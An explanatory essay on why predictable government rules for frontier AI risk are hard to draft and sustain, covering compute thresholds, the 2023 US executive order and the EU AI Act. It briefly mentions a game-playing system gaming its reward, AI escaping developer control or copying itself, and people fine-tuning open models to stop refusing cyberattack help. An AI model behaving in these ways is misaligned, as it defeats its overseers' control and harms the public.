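# Why predictable government rules for frontier AI risk are hard to write and hard to keep

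## What a predictable framework must say, and how fast its subject moves

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. They write software, answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, and carry out increasingly long computer tasks without supervision. Governments worry that such a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could escape its developer's control. In recent years the United States, the European Union, California and the United Kingdom have each tried to decide how government should respond to these risks, through statutes, executive orders or agreements with the companies. These attempts differ greatly in how much of the government's response an outsider can predict.

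Take a developer about to release a new model. Its own tests suggest that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps the people who repair such flaws and also the people who exploit them. The company wants to know what the government will do. Its lawyers have to find out whether the law reaches this company and this model at all. They look for the trigger, meaning the condition that brings a model or company under a rule: an amount of computing, a test result, a level of revenue. They need to know what the company must then do, which could be anything from sending an agency a form to waiting for permission. Somebody has to judge whether the model meets the condition, and it matters a good deal whether that somebody is the company, an auditor or an agency with a secret test. And since a model takes months to build and stays in use long afterwards, the lawyers will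 ask how long the answers are good for. That makes five questions:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What triggers action?
3. What duty follows?
4. Who decides?
5. How can the government change or withdraw the rule?

A predictable framework is a set of published rules from which an outsider can answer all five questions in advance. Such a framework can be strict. A flat ban is predictable, whereas a lenient regime is unpredictable if an official may object at any moment. One missing answer can make the other four useless. For example, a company that knows the duties in detail but not what triggers them can't tell whether they apply to it.

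Governments fail to produce such frameworks in two ways. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing a rule that still covers the intended danger after the technology changes. The durability problem is the difficulty of keeping a rule in force, and applied as written, through new evidence, lobbying and changes of government. Either problem can defeat a framework on its own. The next president may revoke a well-drafted order, and a statute that nobody repeals may no longer cover any dangerous model.

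### Rules against standards

Anyone drafting a law must decide how exact to make it. A legislature that wants safe roads can set a speed limit, or it can require people to drive with reasonable care. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty of care a standard; regulators often call a standard a principle. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock discuss the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a "Speed Limit 55" sign. The sign is overinclusive because it forbids some safe driving above 55 miles per hour, and underinclusive because it fails to forbid some dangerous driving below that speed. Legislatures accept both errors because drivers can follow an exact limit and police can enforce it.

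*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) is the classic account of the work that rules and standards each involve. Rules usually take more work to create, since someone must decide their content beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because each person must guess what they require and each court must work it out afterwards. People are also more likely to behave as lawmakers intend when they can easily find out what the law requires.

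Guessing has a further price, and its direction is less obvious than it looks. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a profit-seeking party that chooses a level $x$ of some harmful activity. Here $x$ can stand for the risk that a developer accepts in a release. The activity brings the party a benefit $B(x)$ and imposes an expected cost $L(x)$ on everyone else. Society does best at the level $x^*$, where one more unit of risk adds exactly as much benefit as harm. If the law publishes $x^*$ as the limit and makes violators pay for the harm, the party chooses $x^*$. Now suppose that nobody knows where a court will draw the line, only that the chance of liability, $F(x)$, rises with $x$. A party that must pay for the whole harm when a court finds it liable expects to keep $B(x)-F(x)L(x)$. Standing at $x^*$, it gains from a little extra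 risk at the rate

$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*)-F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

where the primes mark rates of change. Before the minus sign stands a temptation: the party may escape liability, and then others bear the added harm. After it stands a fear, because each extra unit of risk makes it likelier that the party will pay for everything. Suppose the chance of liability at $x^*$ is 40 per cent and one more unit of risk adds 10 to the expected harm. The temptation is then 6. If that unit also raises the chance of liability by 5 percentage points, and the total expected harm is 100, the fear is 5 and the party takes slightly too much risk. With a total of 200 the fear is 10 and the party is too cautious. Where courts charge only for the harm beyond what a compliant party would have caused, the fear vanishes, and the party always takes too much risk.

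For frontier AI, the model's forecast depends on whether a developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. If it does, the very large possible harms push it towards excessive caution. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A vague duty of care may therefore make developers too cautious about moderate harms and not cautious enough about catastrophic ones.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, nevertheless recommend that regulators start with broad principles for frontier AI, closely monitor how developers meet them, build expertise quickly and write more specific rules over time. They argue that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, so a specific rule would probably lock in the wrong one, and that developers know more than officials do. Their stated assumptions include that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are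 adequate even while they know too little to prescribe them, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Large companies with legal departments probably can, but a citizen or foreign government trying to work out what the state intends learns much less from a principle whose content the company and its regulator settle between them.

### Proxies and how they fail

Because no instrument measures danger directly, drafters of specific rules use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. For frontier AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Toner and Fist, two Washington policy researchers who drew on a series of expert workshops in 2023, explained that officials can define and verify compute fairly easily, and that it tracks ability closely for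 a given type of model. A high threshold also spares small firms, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Neither relationship is fully reliable, especially now that developers add much of a model's ability after the initial training run.

Even the word "frontier" needs defining, because Toner and Fist found people using it both for models at or beyond the cutting edge and for any model above some fixed level of danger. A definition tied to the cutting edge moves with the field, so a model can drop out of coverage when rivals overtake it, even though it has become no safer. A definition tied to danger eventually covers models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the moving definition more workable because it directs a government's attention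 to what it understands least. But that definition is harder on the developer in the earlier example, whose status next year would depend on what competitors release.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Winter and Bullock describe, shows how badly a proxy can go wrong. Congress meant the Act to settle a long quarrel over home taping by letting consumers copy freely and requiring makers of digital recorders to pay royalties. It assumed that digital audio tape would soon be in every home and defined the regulated machines in painstaking detail, but the definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device because it took its files from a hard drive, and acknowledged that this would gut the law. Less than six years after its passage,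 the Act was still in force but obsolete.

An adversary can also exploit the gap. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to get round the ban with a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit, so it would never be "in orbit" under the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979. Companies have similar incentives on a smaller scale. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which people learned to avoid by splitting their payments. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics in general degrade once people optimise against them, and that a regulator who only swaps in a better test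 each time will always be catching up.

Drafting broadly to avoid such gaps brings back the uncertainty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Winter and Bullock note that, read literally, those words cover people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Before courts narrowed the statute, prosecutors charged some defendants for breaking a website's terms of service. When almost everyone breaks a law, people can't tell from its text whom the state will prosecute.

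### The pacing problem and two dilemmas

These difficulties would matter less if lawmakers could fix a failed rule quickly. Legal scholars describe a "pacing problem" in which technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies write rules slowly and courts take years to decide cases. This leaves some activities subject to obsolete laws and others unregulated.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reports that in February 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a tripling in a year, or a doubling in less than eight months if growth was steady. The EU's AI Act took about three years to pass, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the legislators' final approval in spring 2024. If the length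 of tasks agents can complete tripled every year, it would grow 27-fold in three years. American agencies often need years too, because they must normally publish a draft rule, take comments, answer them and then defend the final text in court.

Such rapid change affects both what there is to regulate and how much of it there is. In *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, Leicht recounts how the drafters of the AI Act began with rules for particular deployed systems, added provisions on general-purpose models when those came to dominate the field, and then saw developers turn to methods that make a model use more computing on each answer. By his account, the drafters wrote for the current technology each time, and the technology then changed.

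*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, disputes the belief that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking, and argues that the greater threat is the one law poses to the future. The Audio Home Recording Act is decent evidence for this view, since Congress wrote it around a machine that hardly anyone owned. The article's view is a strong argument against hasty and detailed statutes. It offers less to a developer in a country without a statute, because the government can still intervene, and the developer has no text from which to predict the intervention.

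Acting early and acting late are both risky. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee the harms. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. General-purpose AI is moving through these stages quickly. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, at least 700 million people were already using the leading systems every week.

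Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change, but a rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger may become hard to change too.

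Leicht doubts that any signal would tell a government in time when to regulate. Purchases of computing hardware show that something large is under way but not what, because the same chips serve many purposes. He thinks nobody could have inferred the shift to longer reasoning from them. Effects on jobs, growth or safety are easier to see, but a sudden jump in AI ability could happen before they appear. He concludes that nobody knows enough for comprehensive regulation, but he supports modest steps such as transparency duties. He also opposed a ban on state AI laws, since events might require fast action.

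### How easily a government can undo each instrument

How long a rule lasts depends largely on its legal form. In the United States, a voluntary agreement is the easiest to abandon, because a company can stop honouring it or officials can lose interest without any formal act. An executive order binds federal agencies while it is in force, but the president who signed it or any successor can revoke it without a vote in Congress and usually without public comment.

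An agency rule takes more work to remove. The agency must ordinarily go through notice and comment again and give reasons for the change, and a court can restore the old rule if the reasons are poor. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. A statute is the hardest to undo, because repeal needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress can also displace state statutes with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. A rule can lose its force without being repealed if legislators postpone its start date or officials decline to enforce it.

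Specific rules need updating, but the steps that protect a statute from a hostile successor also hinder a friendly legislator who wants to correct an outdated threshold. The common compromise is to put the duty in a statute and let an agency adjust the details. Toner and Fist assumed that a regulator would need the power to update the criteria for frontier models regularly. But an agency with the power to lower a compute threshold when small models become dangerous can usually also raise it until no model qualifies.

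## The 2023 US order and its computing threshold

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered subjects from guidelines for testing AI to cybersecurity at banks. In section 4.2, a short part of the order, Biden tried to ensure that the government would learn about the most powerful models while companies were still building them. The section identified those models by a single threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, which has since become the standard example of what a computing threshold can and can't do.

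### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Each company had to describe its training plans, say who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the company had to report whatever it had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and the model's ability to copy itself.

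The order did not require anyone to run tests or get permission before releasing a model. But Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the reporting requirement created some pressure to test, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

The order defined these models in two ways. The general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers could not apply that test with confidence before training a model, so the order added an interim test to last until Commerce wrote its own. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as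 DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, stresses how much the two definitions differ. The first depended on subjective judgements about a model, while the second, for general-purpose models, depended only on the number of training operations.

Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

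Biden did this without Congress under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry to judge whether it can supply the national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out the mismatch between this Cold War statute and an order driven by broad worries about "societal harms". Commerce later explained the connection in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already used AI, so the government had to know whether the strongest models were available, reliable and safe from tampering, and what an adversary could do with them. That is a reasonable argument for requesting information, but it doesn't justify much more. Of the five questions a predictable framework must answer, the order dealt quite well with coverage, trigger and duty. A company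 could work out that it had to report a dangerous model, but it couldn't tell what the government would do next, because the order attached no consequence to an alarming report.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau a list of any training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that it was conducting or planned within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If a company had nothing new to declare after filing a report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop. The bureau thought between zero and 15 companies were over the limits for models and clusters, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months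 of one employee's time, which is a very light duty for a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

### Why the drafters counted operations

A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, from the model's planned size and the amount of data. Companies already do this because they have to reserve chips. Most other ways of identifying a dangerous model require the model to exist. A developer can test for hacking skill only after training, and can count users only after release.

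Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs at most 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in twelve weeks would therefore take about 44,000 A100s running at peak speed, and more in practice. Somebody has to sell those chips, house them and supply the power. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability and the concentrated supply chain as two of the main reasons for governing AI through its hardware.

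The main threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was too expensive for small developers to reach. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run that size at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental and without counting staff or failed experiments. At the same prices, reaching the biological threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost about $70,000, which many laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were also unsure that the biological threshold made sense for specialised biological tools, for which researchers have much less evidence that more compute brings more ability.

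A developer can do the calculation for a general-purpose model on the back of an envelope. Training data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, total compute is

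$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Take a model with one trillion parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reports that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens. That gives

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{25},$$

just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just over it. The second developer would have to report and the first would not, although a user would probably struggle to tell the two models apart. Any exact rule has such cases, and this one matters less than it seems to. The compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the gap between 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> amounts to roughly four weeks of growth. A developer that trimmed its data to stay under the line would probably cross it with its next model.

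A more serious ambiguity is which stages of training to count. The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but developers then fine-tune the model in further stages. The order referred to the computing power used to train a model. Commerce's proposal instead referred to a training "run" and defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning, but did not specify whether a company should add the stages together. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total and developers repeated it constantly. That advice was sensible in the first half of 2024 but soon became outdated.

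### How the number drifts away from the danger

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its name from a mistake familiar to AI engineers, which is rewarding a system for something other than what they want it to do. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat that raced well would earn them. Instead, it drove in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire, and never finished the course. Winter and Bullock define governance misspecification as the legal version of this mistake, in which a rule's proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, as in the Audio Home Recording Act.

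A close precedent for the 2023 order is the US limit on supercomputer exports in the 1990s, which was meant to keep hostile states from using the machines to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 it set the threshold at 195. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By then the threshold meant little, because anyone could link cheap, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept the MTOPS measure until 2006. Frequent updates had kept the threshold current for a while, but they could not help once clusters offered the same computing power.

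Officials updating the supercomputer limit knew which way to move it, but there are reasons to move the AI threshold in either direction. One reason to raise it is that chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations and models above the line become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. But researchers also find training methods that get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models can then appear below it.

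The second effect compounds quickly. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of $g$ every year, it falls tenfold in

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years. At threefold a year, $t$ is about 2.1 years, so by the end of 2025 a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model from the time of the order with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At sixfold a year, $t$ is about 1.3 years, and the same thing happens in early 2025.

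Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the value of having a GPT-4-level model already trained falls about fourfold a year as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing per dollar every 2.1 years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a little under threefold a year for algorithms. Winter and Bullock give an older figure for a much simpler task, training a basic image classifier to a fixed accuracy. The cost fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, or nearly fourfold a year, again from both causes combined. These are rough numbers from different tasks and periods, and errors in the annual rate grow over time. Over four years, a threefold annual rate compounds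 to 81-fold, while a sixfold rate compounds to almost 1,300-fold. An official who tried to correct the threshold by formula could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Developers have also moved much of their effort away from pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. This produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length and do better when they spend more computing on each answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Heim and Koessler had allowed for improvements after pre-training, which they thought could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they doubted that such methods would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

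Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in computing at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the order's threshold, and then uses 10,000 times the usual computing on an answer. Four tenfold increases at 0.7 each make 2.8, so the model should perform like one trained with nearly 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A threshold based on training compute would not catch it. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping well before a factor of 10,000, and that the extra computing helps most with problems whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming. Finding flaws in software is arguably that kind of problem.

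Ord also explains why officials can't simply add the computing used to run a model to its training total. Training compute is fixed, but the computing used to run the model depends on the customer and the question, so a threshold that counted it would classify the same model differently from one hour to the next. He considers a lower threshold for models specially trained to use long reasoning, but concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear.

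Developers can also avoid the threshold through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways for developers to stay below a threshold entirely.

The clearest sign that training compute had drifted from capability came in 2025, when Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. If so, a regulator ranking the two by training compute would have placed the weaker model higher. This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Caputo notes that researchers disagreed about whether more pre-training had stopped yielding large improvements, and large-scale reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute.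 A rule that counted every stage of training would capture some of what a pre-training rule misses, but not the compute used when a model is run.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

The strongest critics think the whole approach is mistaken. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only a very crude proxy for danger, but reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. They argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that the choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of the model itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes the same case, calling compute thresholds a simple and clean, "albeit imprecise",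 way to pre-select models for scrutiny.

Regulators in other fields also use crude filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the ecological risk in depth only if it does. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude from such cases that the cruder the proxy, the lighter the duty attached to it should be. By that standard the order was well designed, because its crude threshold triggered only paperwork, and a company whose huge model turned out to be harmless lost only some staff time.

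The filter defence therefore deals well with harmless models above the line, but much less well with dangerous models below it, because nobody takes a closer look at a model that the filter has let through. Doctors who screen for a disease accept many false alarms in order to miss few real cases, and a first filter for dangerous AI should presumably work the same way. The order instead set its threshold high enough to let nearly every existing model through. Commerce wrote that 10<sup>26</sup> exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported above it by July 2024. The drafters wanted to catch the next generation because they thought existing models were not yet very dangerous. That was a reasonable bet while each generation used far more compute than the last. Once developers could improve models in other ways, a model could become much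 more dangerous without reaching the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of these models, but it would also have required more companies to file more forms.

The defence also assumes a second stage, and the order had no binding one. It defined no level of hacking or biological ability at which a company had to add a safeguard or delay a release. The threshold was exact and public, so anyone could do the calculation, unlike with the classified test in the 2026 order, but the threshold only determined who had to report.

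Some of the drift would matter less if officials revised the threshold often. The order told Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". But the usual rulemaking procedure is slow, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. Agencies can sometimes move faster. After the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fit the new limits and kept selling. In October 2023 the bureau waived its usual waiting period and brought tighter limits into force within a week of announcing them. That was still a year after the original restriction, and the bureau had the advantage of responding to a specific product, while no single product shows when a computing threshold has stopped tracking danger.

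### What was working in January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for less than fifteen months.

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce met its first deadline by sending a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. From the answers, the government learned something about the leading companies' plans and tests. The Defense Production Act treats such answers as confidential, so the public could not see them or use them to work out how the government judged a worrying result.

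The permanent system, with its quarterly emails, never started. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed, not final, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which was based on a copy from mid-November. Commerce had left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. Its one proposal kept the main threshold at the interim figure of 10<sup>26</sup> and changed only some details of what counted as a cluster.

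Caputo records that many rules made under the order stayed in place after the revocation until agencies could rescind them. Quarterly reporting could not continue this way because Commerce had never finished the rule. The bureau kept its authority to survey industry, which came from the Defense Production Act itself through a 2012 delegation. A later administration could therefore request the same information without a new statute.

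## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union also uses a computing threshold, but wrote it into statute and attached heavier duties to it. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and covers any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. A developer above the threshold must assess the dangers of its model, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine developers that fail to do so. A developer can usually tell that these duties apply to it, but has much more trouble telling when it has met them.

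### A late addition to the Act

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most of the rest alone. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because its customers decide what to use it for. Member governments started adding provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021. After ChatGPT became popular in the winter of 2022–23, the European Parliament drafted rules for the underlying models.

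France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, a few weeks before the negotiators hoped to finish. They wanted the law to regulate how models were used and to let developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. The negotiators compromised in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and adopt a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models would also have safety duties. But the Act would state those duties in a few lines and leave the detail to a code of practice, which developers would help to write.

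### Which models pose "systemic risk"

The safety duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the Act, systemic risks come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. An explanatory passage of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*). This definition moves with the frontier, as Toner and Fist preferred, so whether it covers a company depends partly on its rivals' models.

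The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, or about $7 million of computing at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024. "Cumulative" covers fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data as well as pre-training, which settles a question that the US Commerce Department left open. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

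When it notifies the Commission, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its computing total, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough (EY, 2025). The argument must rest on what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

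This combination handles drift in both directions better than Biden's order did. Suppose leading developers train with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and a smaller company uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The presumption covers the smaller company's model, but the company has a good case for rebuttal because its model is well behind the best. Now suppose a company with unusually efficient methods matches the leaders using only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The presumption misses that model, but the general definition still covers it, and the Commission can designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what officials must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Biden's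 order had no procedure for covering an individual dangerous model below its threshold.

This flexibility creates uncertainty for the company in the second example. Below 10<sup>25</sup>, its status depends on which models the Commission regards as the most advanced, and as Technology's Legal Edge notes, the Commission has broad leeway in judging that. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the company at least knows its initial status. The Act requires the Commission to revise the threshold when the technology makes it necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, even though a training run of that size was no longer exceptional by then.

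### The Commission's guidelines, and what happens when someone modifies a model

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They explain how the Commission intends to interpret the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, as the Commission had noted in an earlier consultation paper (European Commission, 2025).

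The Act is vague about when a model counts as general-purpose, so the guidelines had to settle it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and the final text, shows that officials first proposed a training threshold of about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. In the final text they chose 10<sup>23</sup> and also required that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials made this tenfold increase in three months, without a vote. The change suited small developers, and it suggests that officials were choosing a workable number rather than measuring a boundary.

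Many companies never train a model from scratch but take an existing one and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* sets out the indicative test. If the original model took $C$ operations to train, the modifier becomes a provider when it uses more than

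$$\frac{C}{3}$$

operations on the modification. For an original trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or roughly $23 million at the 2024 prices. The modifier's duties then cover only its modification, as Orrick explains.

Often the modifier does not know $C$, because developers seldom publish it. If the modifier could not be expected to find out or estimate $C$, and the original model poses systemic risk, the guidelines substitute 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit then falls to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which costs about $2.3 million to reach. A company modifying the same model in the same way can therefore become a provider after spending a tenth as much, because the original developer did not publish $C$.

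The test reliably exempts ordinary customers from a provider's duties, because their fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. But someone who downloads an open model can also use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train it to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks, which may make it considerably more dangerous. That person would have no provider's duties unless the Commission decided that the change was significant anyway. It could do so, since the one-third test is only indicative, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) warns that the Commission may change its approach as the technology and the market develop.

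### One duty, from the Act to a test result

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it. The Act does not specify how much remaining risk would require a company to hold back a release. The guidelines mostly add detail about timing. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider must manage the risk from then on.

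The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. Two of its chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a procedure for meeting the one-line requirement in Article 55.

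The provider first writes a safety framework describing how it will manage risk, much like the policies several developers had already adopted voluntarily. It must always consider four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list includes threats to fundamental rights. For each danger, the provider defines levels of risk in advance and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, estimates the risk, allows a margin for error and compares the result with the levels it set. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. It sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the Commission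 department that supervises these models.

For cyberattacks, a company might define its unacceptable level of risk as a model that can break into a well-defended network without expert help. It then has to choose tests that represent such a network. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the company must decide whether that counts as being able to do it, and how much higher the figure might be if a skilled attacker spent a month improving the model's tools. If it concludes that the model has reached the unacceptable level but that its filters will stop most attackers, it must judge whether stopping most of them is enough. The Code requires the company to give reasons for these choices and to keep up with the best available methods, but it leaves the decisions to the company, and the AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. Two careful companies could test the same model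 and decide differently, and an outsider who had read the Act, the guidelines and the Code could not predict which would release it.

This is a defensible way to regulate a danger nobody can measure well, and it resembles the principles-first approach of Schuett and colleagues. Its weakness is that the company with the most to gain from releasing a model is also the first to judge the model's risk. Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders on this point in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Future Society and other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. That capacity is still modest. 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40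 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

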